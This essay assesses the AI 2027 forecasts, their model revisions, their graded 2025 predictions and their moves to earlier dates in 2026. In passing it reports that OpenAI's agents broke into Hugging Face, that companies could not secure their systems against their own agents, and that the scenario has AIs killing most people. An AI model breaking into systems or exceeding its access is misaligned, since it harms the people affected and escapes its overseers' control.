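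They argued that large corrections are normal in such a young field. For example, fixing a mistake in an earlier model by the researcher Tom Davidson had moved its date from about 2040 to about 2030. They also decided that they should have given superexponential growth more weight than the original 45%, which on its own would have moved their forecast earlier.

### The new model

At the end of December the AI Futures Project replaced the April models with a new one, which it described in *AI Futures Model* (2025).

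The model tracks "effective compute", the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Companies increase it by buying more chips and finding better algorithms. They need researchers and experiments to find those algorithms, and as AIs improve, they do more of the researchers' work.

The model first estimates when AI will automate coding. Like the first of the April models, it extends METR's trend until AI's time horizon is long enough, in the forecaster's view, for AI to replace a company's programmers. The trend can slow if companies run short of chips, money or staff, or speed up if AI accelerates research or growth is superexponential.

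A company with automated coding still needs people to choose experiments and interpret the results, a skill the authors call "research taste". The model next estimates how long an AI will take to match the company's best researcher. Automated coding helps only up to a point, because thousands of AI programmers can't run more experiments than the company has chips for.

Finally, AI does all the research. To test whether progress then keeps accelerating, the authors assume that only research taste improves, with no extra chips or coding, and compare how long each doubling of research speed takes with the one before. In the April model, each doubling took about 0.7 times as long as the previous one, so progress accelerated sharply. In the new model's central case, each takes about 1.2 times as long.

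Suppose the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings take about 19 months with a ratio of 0.7, but 13 years with a ratio of 1.2. Progress in the full model isn't that slow, because computing power keeps growing and coding keeps improving. The authors were very unsure of the ratio. Doublings got faster in 38% of their simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the April model.

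### Where the three to five years came from

With every setting at Lifland's median, the old time-horizon model gave a superhuman coder in January 2027 if growth was superexponential and in September 2028 if it was exponential. The new one gave December 2031, which is between three and a quarter and five years later. The version of the announcement that elifland, bhalstead and colleagues (2025) posted on LessWrong as *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* originally put the difference at about three years. The project later changed this to "about 3-5 years" and broke down the larger figure:

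| Change | Effect on the date |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about the growth of time horizons | about 1 year later |
| Less help from AI before it automates coding | about 2 years later |
| Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff | about 1 year later |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | about 1 year later |

The two years attributed to AI's help have several causes. The old model left out the fact that improvements to algorithms get harder to find, so if AI doubled the speed of research and stayed at that level, the model would have doubled the rate of progress forever. It also assumed that AIs would help a lot well before they could replace programmers. The bug caused about half of that error, and an optimistic choice of formula caused the rest.

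The project clearly attributes only 0.6 of the five years to new results, namely that 80% time horizons had grown more slowly than Lifland's median settings predicted. Even that figure leaves out the strong result of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at the 50% level. The project said that improvements to its modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

Lifland moved his date mainly because he and his critics found mistakes in the reasoning behind the April forecast, and less because AI milestones had arrived late. Most of those mistakes could have been found in April. The authors deserve credit for correcting them and paying people to look for more, but the mistakes meant that the model's dates were already too early when they published it, whatever AI companies did afterwards.

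### From superhuman coder to automated coder

The project also changed its main coding milestone from a superhuman coder, which had to be much faster and more numerous than a company's best engineers, to an automated coder, which only has to replace the company's existing programmers. Under the official test, the AI is placed in a present-day AI company and given 5% of the company's computing power. It qualifies if the company would make as much progress with only AI coders as with only human coders.

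An automated coder is an easier milestone than a superhuman coder, so it should arrive earlier. With Lifland's settings, the new model's median for an automated coder was late 2030, about a year before its date for a superhuman coder. Comparing the old model's date for a superhuman coder with the new model's date for an automated coder therefore understates the delay by about a year. The project avoided this by comparing the two models' dates for a superhuman coder.

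Lifland's own forecast for an automated coder was mid-2032, later than the model's, with a 10% chance by mid-2027 and a 10% chance after 2085. He allowed for mistakes he hadn't found and for companies possibly running short of training data. In April, his median for a superhuman coder, a harder milestone, had been 2030. His coding date had therefore moved later by about two years, or about three after adjusting for the difference between the milestones.

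For AGI he instead chose a date about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model's last steps were too slow because it left out AI's effect on chip design and the wider economy.

He also raised the time horizon he thought an AI would need, from ten years of work for a superhuman coder in April to 125 years for an automated coder in December, even though the automated coder was the easier milestone. This adds between three and four doublings, or about 16 months if each takes four and a half months. The two numbers are so far apart that he can't have been very sure what time horizon would be enough.

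### How much the new date depended on judgment

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) counts 33 adjustable parameters in the AI Futures Model and uses only eight in its own model. It criticises the larger model for relying too heavily on time horizons. The parameter that determines whether time-horizon doublings get easier could by itself move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

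Kokotajlo had noticed the same problem. When he replaced superexponential growth with plain exponential growth and kept his other settings the same, his date for an automated coder moved five years later, to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time seen since 2024, about four months, the date was 2030.

A physicist commenting on the announcement told the AI Futures Project that superexponential growth seemed "unphysical". A programmer might do ten years of actual programming in a career, so an AI with a ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. Chess programs surpassed the best human players long ago, but they have kept improving at a steady rate and their ratings are still finite.

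Kokotajlo replied with a simple model in which people and AIs both achieve more on a task the longer they work. For now AIs start ahead, but people gain more from each extra hour and eventually overtake them. Once an AI gains at least as much per hour as a person does, the person never catches up, and the AI's time horizon is infinite. The physicist objected that achievement must eventually level off for both. Kokotajlo agreed but thought the conclusion still held. He also accepted that it was reasonable to assume exponential growth and a shorter required time horizon.

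That alternative doesn't necessarily give a later date. The physicist thought an 80% horizon of one month might already be enough for a superhuman coder. Greenblatt's plain exponential trend reaches one month in mid-2029, about when Kokotajlo's superexponential settings gave an automated coder.

Kokotajlo wrote that he felt AI was less than five years from fully automating coding, but that his intuition was probably wrong and he was mostly following the model. He did this even though he believed that "What 2026 Looks Like" had succeeded almost entirely on intuition. He kept the model's median but widened the range, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that AGI still wouldn't exist in 2050.

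He also mentioned private information that pointed to somewhat earlier dates. He planned to return to the question within three months and said he expected to move his dates earlier then. This breaks the no-drift rule, because his December forecast should already have included the move he expected. Perhaps he wanted to wait until he had reasons he could discuss in public, but then the published median wasn't quite what he believed.

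He listed the public evidence that would change his mind during 2026. If time horizons kept growing at their current pace, he would move his date earlier, though he thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely than not. He would count a quadrupling of AI companies' revenue as evidence for an earlier date, and only a doubling as evidence for a later one. He also wanted reliable measurements of coding uplift, which he thought would be a better trend to extrapolate than METR's time horizons.

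### The argument over the title

In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X, "Things seem to be going somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario." He added that the authors' timelines had been longer than 2027 when they published and were now a bit longer still. (The team later estimated that events in 2025 had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace.)

The post drew attention to the scenario's title. A title can name the year a story is set in without being a forecast, but many more people see a title than read a probability distribution. By November the authors' medians were also further from 2027 than they had been in April.

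On 22 November, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the front page of AI 2027, whose title had misled some readers. They wrote that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". They linked those two words to a tutorial on lopsided histograms.

The new model set off a second round of news coverage in January 2026. The Guardian reported that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom", in a story the Irish Examiner ran as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The story correctly explained that he now expected autonomous coding to take longer than he had first predicted. TechCentral.ie reported that the team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and its forecast for superintelligence to 2034.

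Inc. made a much larger error in its story *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027* (2026), which begins with the claim that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. In the scenario, the AIs kill almost everyone in 2030, and only in one of the two endings.

The project replied that journalists had wrongly compared the most likely year from April 2025 with a median-type figure from the new model, which would normally be later anyway. It also said that several had mistaken the dates on the model's website for Kokotajlo's, when they came from Lifland's settings, which gave later dates. The project had noted this in the website's top left corner, but it changed the default to Kokotajlo's settings after the articles appeared.

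Both complaints are correct. Whether the journalists should have known better is less clear, because the medians were hard to find in April 2025. The front page used the words "best guess", while the first footnote described the scenario as "something like our mode" and put the authors' median somewhat later, without giving it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, a commenter who quoted this footnote in the authors' defence admitted that it apparently didn't give Kokotajlo's figure of 2028. The accompanying timelines forecast gave Lifland's and Jurkovic's dates for a superhuman coder, but not Kokotajlo's.

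Kokotajlo had announced his median on social media in February, and Alexander mentioned it in his launch post on Astral Codex Ten. Even so, the blogger Zvi missed it, despite analysing the forecast at length. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, he praised Kokotajlo for moving his median from 2027 to 2028 in response to events since publication, but Kokotajlo had moved it two months before publication. Journalists on deadline, with less time to study the forecast, were likely to make the same mistake.

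The project concedes the point in its reply, calling the comparison "wrong, but tricky" because it hadn't reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently. That is a fair summary, although the authors chose both the title and the footnote.

The size of the delay depends a great deal on what one compares:

| Comparison | Before | After | Apparent delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario's year with the reported date for superintelligence | 2027 | 2034 | 7 years |
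| Kokotajlo's AGI median | 2028 | December 2030 | 2 to 3 years |
| Lifland's AGI median | 2031 | January 2035 | about 4 years |

The press therefore made Kokotajlo's revision look much larger than it was. But Lifland's median did move by about four years on a like-for-like comparison. One supporter had written under the December announcement that a four-year slip, from 2027 to 2031, made them lose some trust in the team's forecasts. The size of that slip was about right for Lifland, although the supporter had mixed up different kinds of date.

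### How well the revisions were justified

The authors had published dates for their milestones in April, but they hadn't explained how a late milestone would change their AGI dates, so nobody can tell from the April text whether "somewhat slower" should have made Kokotajlo's date two months later or two years later. His December list for 2026 was better because it included revenue figures, but it gave only the direction in which he would move his date.

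Lifland's July revision is easier to check. His April median of 2030 for a superhuman coder already included an allowance for flaws in the models. Correcting the flaws that were later found gave medians of late 2029 and early 2030, almost the same as his own. He later said he was glad he had made this allowance. But in July he still postponed his AGI date by two years, so he must have added a new allowance for mistakes, given a lot of weight to METR's trial, or both.

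By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median later four times in a row, counting his change from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025. This is weak evidence that he was reacting too slowly, because several of the moves reflect the same gradual loss of confidence that AI progress would be very fast in 2025, rather than responses to new information each time.

When a reader asked about AI 2027's prediction that AIs would learn continuously by January 2027, Kokotajlo guessed that this would come in 2029 or 2030. He then wrote that the scenario was "still basically right" about the sequence of events, which would just take about two years longer. This is Tetlock's "off on timing" defence. In January 2026 the most distinctive parts of the sequence, from automated coding onwards, hadn't happened, so there was no evidence that he had got them right.

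METR's time horizons had been growing faster since 2024. He thought it plausible but unlikely that this was the start of the superexponential growth he had predicted. Other benchmarks had sped up too, including ones he didn't expect to grow superexponentially, and he thought the more likely cause was a burst of spending on reinforcement learning that companies couldn't keep increasing at the same rate.

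## How AI 2027's predictions for 2025 were graded

In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote that events were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario, but gave no figure. In the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (12 February 2026), he and Lifland estimated that measurable progress up to the end of 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They thought most of their descriptive predictions were on schedule.

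The post also explains how they turn a grade into a forecast. They write a detailed story, wait, and check whether events are roughly following it. If so, they measure how fast and stretch or shrink the rest of the story's timeline to match. This improved on the April 2025 text, which had no rule for converting a late milestone into a new date, though they published the rule together with the results.

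### One multiplier, and how to average fifteen

The AI 2027 team gave each measurable prediction a pace multiplier, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. In the scenario, the leading company reaches $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI got there in October. Counting from the start of April, the predicted rise took two and a half months, to the middle of June, and the actual rise took six, to the start of October. The multiplier is therefore 2.5 ÷ 6, or about 0.42. Lifland later gave the team's figure as 44%, and the small difference is probably due to the choice of dates.

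OpenAI did better on revenue than on valuation. AI 2027 predicted that the leading company would be earning $18 billion a year, and OpenAI reached a rate of about $20 billion. The team averaged the valuation and revenue multipliers to get 80% for the category, so revenue alone must have scored about 116%.

Averaging the categories in different ways gave between 58% and 66%. Taking the 15 predictions one by one gave higher figures, with a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The authors published these too but called them a worse guide, because seven of the 15 predictions are about computing power. They are most unsure how capable an AI a given amount of computing power will produce, and they can track capabilities directly.

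This is a good reason, and it led them to headline the less flattering number. The same problem affected the score of the 2021 story, where one underlying trend could raise or lower the score by several marks. But averaging by category also has a drawback, because a category that rests on a single shaky estimate, as research uplift did, counts as much as all seven predictions about computing power.

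### The benchmark that hardly moved

The biggest surprise was SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. According to AI Futures Project, the actual best score was 74.5%, achieved by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, so the score rose by about a fifth of the predicted amount.

Participants in a survey about AI in 2025 also overshot, predicting 88% by the end of the year when the result was 81%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* argues that forecasters as a group shouldn't change their views much in response to overshooting, but that individuals may have more reason to. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but someone can expect fast progress on benchmarks and still have a late date for AGI because they think benchmarks are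 a poor guide to it. The miss should give such a person less reason to revise their date than it gives Lifland, who puts more trust in benchmarks.

Outside reviewers disagreed about how bad the miss was. The LessWrong post *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* had already found AI agents behind in July 2025. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) was more lenient. It listed scores of 80% for Opus 4.1 in August and 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, and called this remarkably close to the prediction. These are probably the higher scores that Anthropic reported alongside its ordinary ones, obtained by letting the model try each problem several times and choosing the best attempt. Even by these scores, the prediction still hadn't come true a month late.

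The same review reported a better result on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks. A new record comfortably beat the score predicted for mid-2025, about a month late. A commenter on the more pessimistic post thought OSWorld probably had serious grading problems, which would make both early misses and late successes on it less informative.

SWE-bench Verified had serious problems too. Eleven days after the grades came out, OpenAI, which had produced the "Verified" version of the test, said it was no longer a good measure of coding ability. According to The Decoder's article *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

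The whole benchmark has 500 problems, so about 82 of them, or 16%, were faulty. An AI that wrote correct code every time but couldn't guess what the faulty tests wanted might score no more than about 84%, just below the 85% that AI 2027 had predicted.

The first of Tetlock's seven defences, that the test of the forecast was flawed, doesn't work very well here. The best score in mid-2025 was still more than nine points below that ceiling, so the faulty tests explain only a small part of the miss. Models that had seen some of the problems should also have found a high score easier to reach. The audit does limit what anyone should conclude about AI progress in general, since a score that depends on memory, luck and bad tests as well as skill can stall for reasons that have little to do with ability.

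### Why research uplift scored 17%

Research uplift, the prediction that mattered most for AGI dates, did even worse. The team put its progress at only 17% of the predicted pace. One outside reviewer took this to mean that uplift itself was 17% of the predicted amount, and argued that the 65% average mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centres.

After METR's trial of AI coding tools, Lifland and Kokotajlo lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping in early 2025. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old one for the start of the scenario. Kokotajlo said AI's help had grown at roughly the rate they had expected, but from a lower starting level.

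An invented example shows how this can give such a low score. Suppose a forecaster believes in January that AI is speeding up research by 10%, and predicts 30% by the end of the year. She later learns that AI was slowing research by 5% in January and speeding it up by 13% at the end of the year. Measured from her January estimate, AI gained 3 of the predicted 20 points, or 15% of the predicted pace, but measured from the true January figure, it gained 18 points, or 90%.

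Neither number describes her mistake properly. If the line rises by about the 20 points a year she predicted but starts 15 points too low, it reaches each level about nine months late, and the delay is still about nine months next year. A multiplier represents the error as slower progress, which would make the delay grow for as long as the scenario runs. The authors admitted that a "pace" was not a natural way to describe this item.

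It is fair to call the 17% figure harsh, but the scenario's 2027 events depend on the level of uplift, which its authors estimated was most of a year behind. That estimate was still a guess. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog pointed out that METR's trial was almost the only source that timed people's work, and that Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups from 30% to 700% with Claude Opus 4.6. One of the authors responded that they really wished they had better estimates.

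The authors judged computing power to be mostly on pace, with the possible exception of the largest training run. They thought no leading company had done one much bigger than the run for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, before the scenario came out. Companies reveal little about the size of their training runs, and the authors said they were extremely uncertain about this judgment.

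### Two scores for the same time horizon

METR's 80% time horizon was on schedule by one comparison and behind schedule by another. It advanced at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the April 2025 forecasting model, counting only runs that reach a superhuman coder in March 2027. It advanced at 0.66 times the pace of the curve in AI 2027's graph, which neither of the April models had produced.

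The right grade for the published prediction is 0.66, because readers were entitled to hold the authors to the graph. It was part of AI 2027, and two of the authors had used it to track new models. Readers could have run the April model and picked out the runs that hit March 2027, but hardly anyone did, and the authors drew attention to that trajectory only after critics found the error. If the horizon had moved faster than the graph's curve, it's hard to believe that anyone on the team would have asked to throw out the comparison.

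The 1.04 is instead meant for judging whether the reasoning behind the April model needs to change, and a badly drawn picture doesn't matter for that purpose. AI Futures Project added that if its newer model had existed in April 2025, the score would have fallen between the two scores.

A score near 1 doesn't show that AI was heading for a superhuman coder in 2027, because the possible curves had barely separated by the end of 2025. If the horizon was 15 minutes in March 2025 and the first doubling took four and a half months, a plain exponential gives 60 minutes nine months later. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches about 65 minutes, and at 15% less it reaches about 69. These figures leave out any help from AI research assistants. METR's measurements aren't nearly precise enough to detect a five-minute difference, yet with Lifland's April settings,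 the plain exponential led to a superhuman coder in spring 2031 and the 10% curve led to one in spring 2028.

### From a pace to a date

The scenario starts in April 2025. The authors take its coding to be fully automated by the start of 2027, 21 months later, and superintelligence to arrive by the start of 2028, after 33 months. Dividing both numbers by a pace gives new dates:

| Pace | Where the figure comes from | Coding automated | Superintelligence |
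|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | Lowest average by category | April 2028 | End of 2029 |
| 0.65 | Headline figure | December 2027 | June 2029 |
| 0.75 | Mean of the 15 predictions | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| 0.84 | Median of the 15 predictions | May 2027 | July 2028 |

So the choice of average moves the first date by eleven months and the second by about a year and a half.

The forecasters then adjusted the 65% result because they expected companies' computing power and research staff to grow more slowly in future. With this adjustment, their newer model moved the period between automated coding and superintelligence to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

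The second date in each row is much less trustworthy than the first. Nearly all the graded predictions for 2025 concerned AI that still needed people to do the research. In the scenario's 2027, AI does the research itself, and no result from 2025 could test whether that would produce a fiftyfold speed-up. Stretching that year to eighteen months assumes that the scenario is wrong only about the speed of this part.

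Kokotajlo and Lifland had moved their dates later before they published any grades. The adjusted result of mid-2028 for automated coding was earlier than Kokotajlo's median at the time, 2029, and much earlier than Lifland's, in the early 2030s. The press nevertheless mostly treated the grade as news of a delay. Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) reported that progress had run at two-thirds of the expected pace, that AGI would "thus" take longer, and that the forecasters had updated their estimate to between 2029 and 2032.

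By spring, the AI Futures Project was citing the same 65% as a reason to expect AI sooner. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) called events "close to being on track" and noted that at this pace an automated coder would arrive in 2028. Both readings are valid, because 65% is slow to someone who expected 100% and fast to someone who expected 50%.

### The grades without numbers

The authors also commented on each prose passage in the 2025 chapters and said that most of these predictions were on pace. They did not score the predictions or rate their difficulty, so this assessment is hard to compare with any other, including the 2021 story's score of 54% for its first three years.

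Some of the predictions were clearly correct. In the scenario, companies advertise agents that can order a burrito, but few people use them. OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025 with an animation of it booking a trip on Expedia, and it struggled to find users. Observer reports similar trouble for the browsers with built-in agents from OpenAI and Perplexity, and for a checkout feature that OpenAI piloted with Walmart. Coding agents did much better. By September, Anthropic's Claude Code was earning at a rate of over $500 million a year. In the scenario, people give such agents orders through Slack or Teams. The graders noted that few people seemed to do this, but judged the prediction correct in spirit.

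Other passages needed no foresight. When AI 2027 came out, companies already had written specifications for how their models should behave. The authors said so, and called this prediction "an easy one".

They conceded that the scenario was clearly wrong about the leading company's advantage, which it put at three to nine months and they estimated at zero to two. A reader of the AI Futures Project blog thought even this estimate was generous, because different companies led in different areas and the authors hadn't said which one was ahead overall. The same reader noted that the scenario's leading company keeps its new model, Agent-1, to itself for months, while in early 2026 customers seemed to get the best coding models after only about a month. One of the authors agreed and said he had forgotten to mention it. The difference matters because much of the scenario depends on a company getting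 far ahead in secret.

Another reader asked how predictions about Agent-1 could be mostly correct when Agent-1 didn't exist. According to the project's own graph, Agent-1 needed an 80% time horizon of between a week and a month of work. The objection is strong, because the authors compared the general picture of late 2025 with the one in the scenario, and the two can match quite well even if Agent-1, the system at the centre of the scenario, doesn't exist.

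The authors' verdict on biological weapons was the most doubtful. In the scenario, Agent-1 could give terrorists substantial help with such weapons. The authors called this on track because OpenAI had raised its rating of its models' biological capabilities to "High" and Anthropic had applied its stricter ASL-3 safeguards. A reader replied that both companies had acted as a precaution. Such precautions are weak evidence that a model can give that much help. Anthropic had said only that it "could not rule out" needing the safeguards, and the studies behind these decisions mainly concerned help for novices, with little evidence about practical laboratory work.

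The graders left one case open. AI 2027 had predicted that 2025 would bring no more incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Google's Gemini telling a user to die. In July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began calling itself "MechaHitler". A footnote in AI 2027 had excluded anything users deliberately provoked, but users had provoked only some of Grok's output. A strict grader would probably call the prediction a miss, because the footnote doesn't cover the rest.

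### The regrades of July and August 2026

A note added to the February post in July 2026 put the pace at about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90% in a fuller update, depending on which measures are included and how they are averaged. At those speeds, the scenario's automated coding would arrive between March and October 2027.

The February and August figures are not directly comparable because the grading method changed between them. The August grading left out predictions that had gone out of date, including the mid-2025 benchmarks and the late-2025 figures for computing power. It also left out the computing budget of China's leading company, for lack of data, and began to estimate uplift separately for public and internal models. If the two figures did measure the same thing, a pace of 65% over the nine months to December 2025 and 75% over the sixteen months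 to the end of July 2026 would mean that progress sped up to about 88% in the first seven months of 2026.

Dropping the mid-2025 benchmarks removed the SWE-bench miss. It also removed computing predictions that had mostly been on pace, so the change didn't discard only failures. Still, readers can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 75% came from actual AI progress and how much from changing which predictions were counted. In February, the choice of average alone had made a difference of ten points.

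AI companies' revenue and valuations certainly contributed. Lifland said in spring 2026 that revenue was further ahead of the scenario than when the team did its grading, and that valuations had gone from 44% of the predicted pace to about on trend. In February he had used OpenAI's official valuation of $500 billion. By spring OpenAI had caught up a lot on either of two measures. Its official valuation was $852 billion, against a trillion in the scenario, and a discussion of his claim also covered secondary markets, where investors trade existing shares and the price put the company at a bit over a trillion.

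The largest error in the August grades was on public salience, meaning how important the public thinks AI is. *AI 2027* had tied its prediction to one survey, which showed no increase. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* suggests that the forecast perhaps should have used a better measure, because AI seemed much more prominent than a year before.

A commenter under the LessWrong edition trusted the survey more than the authors' impression, because people who follow AI mostly meet others who do. The commenter said most of the public had not heard about the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, or had dismissed it as hype. One of the authors accepted that a reader who knew nothing else should go by the survey. He also relayed a better objection, which he tentatively attributed to Stefan Schubert: public attention doesn't affect how fast AI improves, so this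 prediction shouldn't be used to estimate that speed. The commenter agreed. Leaving the prediction out would have been more convincing if the authors had done it before they knew the score.

The August update also covers the scenario's descriptions of 2026. The authors thought the chapter on early 2026, which is about automating coding, was very accurate, and the chapter on mid-2026 was "more of a miss". China had not merged its AI projects under state control, and American companies had not reached the level of security in the scenario, since they couldn't even secure their systems against their own agents. In both editions of the update, the authors still considered it "basically right" that China's best models were about six months behind. The blog version gives a gap of about seven months on Epoch AI's index of capabilities, while the LessWrong version gives four and argues that the index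 probably understates the gap.

Progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace is a good result compared with other people's forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed 18 months of predictions, including his own, and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, did worst, and AI experts also expected progress to be too slow. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that someone who expected what these leaders promised in six months to take six to eighteen months would have done well. That is 33% to 100% of the promised pace, so AI 2027 did better than much of that range.

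### What they said they would watch in 2026

The February post lists the evidence the authors planned to follow during the year, with the scenario's levels for the end of 2026.

| Measure | Scenario's level for the end of 2026 | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Research uplift | 1.9 times | Estimates differ widely, and most are for coding alone |
| Leading company's revenue | $55 billion a year | Ahead of the scenario by spring |
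| Leading company's valuation | $2.5 trillion | About on trend by spring, on secondary-market prices |
| 80% time horizon | About three weeks of work, or about a year | Slower growth on OpenAI's own tasks |

Revenue was the clearest evidence. Claude Code's revenue passed $2.5 billion a year in early February, nine months after its release, and the AI Futures Project reported that Anthropic's total revenue was still growing tenfold each year. Lifland later read the scenario's valuation for December 2026 as $3 trillion, not $2.5 trillion.

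The speedup from using AI, or uplift, remained unclear. In February the authors had an Anthropic survey in which the typical member of technical staff claimed to code twice as fast with AI. By April the average claim was four times as fast. Greenblatt privately put the gain in research labour at 1.7 times, and Kokotajlo put the gain in coding at 2. METR's estimate was 1.04 to 1.2. These figures differ so much that a grader could place uplift ahead of schedule or far behind. Most of them also cover only coding, while the scenario's 1.9 is for research as a whole.

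The two time-horizon levels come from the April 2025 model and the newer one, each set to reach the scenario's milestones on time. One level is a year of work (2,000 hours) and the other is three weeks (120 hours), about a seventeenfold difference. A reader asked which was the prediction. If the horizon at the end of 2026 is 400 hours, the authors could truthfully report that it was well ahead of one model and well behind the other. They also warned that horizons would become harder to measure as AIs improved.

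In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam suggests looking at real work instead. He finds that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's own research tasks grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario's curve predicts. *AI 2027* made its prediction about METR's tasks, so the slower growth on OpenAI's tasks doesn't strictly count as a miss. It may still be the more important result, because a company will only replace its programmers if AI can do the messy jobs they do. Lifland had set such a long required horizon partly because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones. Naam's comparison covers only a few months at one company, and he notes that Anthropic hasn't released data of the same quality.

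The AI 2027 team also planned to follow newer benchmarks, but AI 2027 contains no predictions for most of them because they didn't exist when the team wrote it. It does predict a few scores for early 2026, including 80% on OSWorld. In March, a reader of the AI Futures Project blog had ChatGPT collect published results, and ChatGPT reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had scored 75% on the revised version of OSWorld.

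In February, the authors guessed that at the end of 2026 it would still be hard to be very confident about whether AI's rapid takeoff would begin in 2027. This means they had named no development whose absence in December would rule out a 2027 takeoff.

### The grading and the five questions

AI 2027 included nearly all the markers when it was published in April 2025, and its authors mostly kept to the original wording when they graded the numerical predictions. They counted SWE-bench as a miss and gave no credit for coming close. They graded the prose predictions much more loosely. A prediction could count as correct if it was right in spirit, and a precautionary safety rating could be accepted in place of a demonstrated ability.

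It is harder to say whether they changed their beliefs by the right amount, because their method converts a pace into a date but doesn't determine how much weight that date should get relative to their other models. Kokotajlo first gave a figure in August, when he moved his date one month earlier because of the grading. A pace of 75% pointed to an automated coder in mid-2027, and his main model pointed somewhat later. The adjustment was small for a method they had described as an additional way of forecasting, but he had good reason to be cautious because the result depends heavily on which predictions go into the average.

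The graders did not treat hits and misses quite alike. When uplift and public salience scored badly, they explained why the measure might be unfair. They paid less attention to whether revenue overstated their accuracy, although the August update lists several things besides better AI that can raise it, such as the share of its computers that a company uses to serve customers. But they kept the low uplift score in the February average, which lowered their headline figure.

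## How the dates moved earlier again in 2026

In December 2025 Kokotajlo said he expected to move his dates earlier within three months. He moved them earlier in April, August and November 2026, with the largest change in November. Lifland also moved his dates earlier each time.

| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
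| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(The December announcement gave Lifland's first date as mid-2032, but the April update gives his starting point as early 2032.)

The superhuman AI researcher is the harder milestone. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best human researchers without using AI.

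### Four reasons in April

The AI Futures Project gave four reasons for the April move:

- It switched to a new version of METR's time-horizon measurements, version 1.1.
- It added results for three new models, Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- Both men shortened their estimate of how long a time horizon takes to double. It had been 5.5 months, and became 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
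- Kokotajlo reduced the 80% time horizon that he thought an automated coder needs, from three years of work to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him.

The first three overlap, since most of the evidence for faster doubling came from the new version and the new models. In December, Kokotajlo had named continued growth in time horizons as one of his signposts, so he moved his dates in the direction he had said he would.

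The team also mentioned some softer evidence: researchers they respect at AI companies kept saying that AI would automate research sooner than the team expected. The team gave this little weight because many other researchers disagree, but pointed out that if nobody at the companies believed in such early dates, that would be a good reason to doubt the dates.

By a rough calculation, Kokotajlo's shorter doubling time brings the date forward by 19 months, and lowering the requirement from three years of work to one brings it forward by another six. Suppose the 80% horizon starts at one hour and grows exponentially. Reaching three years of work (6,000 hours) takes 12.6 doublings, which is 69 months at the old doubling time and 50 months at the new one. Reaching one year (2,000 hours) takes 11 doublings, or 44 months at the new doubling time. Both effects are smaller in the superexponential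 model Kokotajlo actually used, where the last doublings are the quickest.

Lifland's date moved more than a year and a half earlier though his requirement did not change. So Kokotajlo's date would have moved much earlier in April even if he had kept his own requirement at three years.

### Learning, or a moved marker?

The change can be defended as learning because the milestone stayed the same. It is still reached when a company would rather lose its programmers than its AI. The required horizon is only a guess about how well an AI must do on METR's tasks before that happens, and in December forecasters had little experience of what an AI with a horizon of many hours could do for a working programmer. If Opus 4.6 was more useful than Kokotajlo expected from a model with its score, he had reason to think a lower score would be enough.

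Greenblatt made a similar revision and explained it more fully. He had expected AIs' 50% time horizon to be about four times as long on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check as on METR's tasks. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he estimated that it was around 20 times as long, said that well over 100 times was plausible, and called this a clear error in his earlier predictions. His correction is larger than Kokotajlo's, and it shows that an AI's METR score is only a rough guide to what it can do on other kinds of work.

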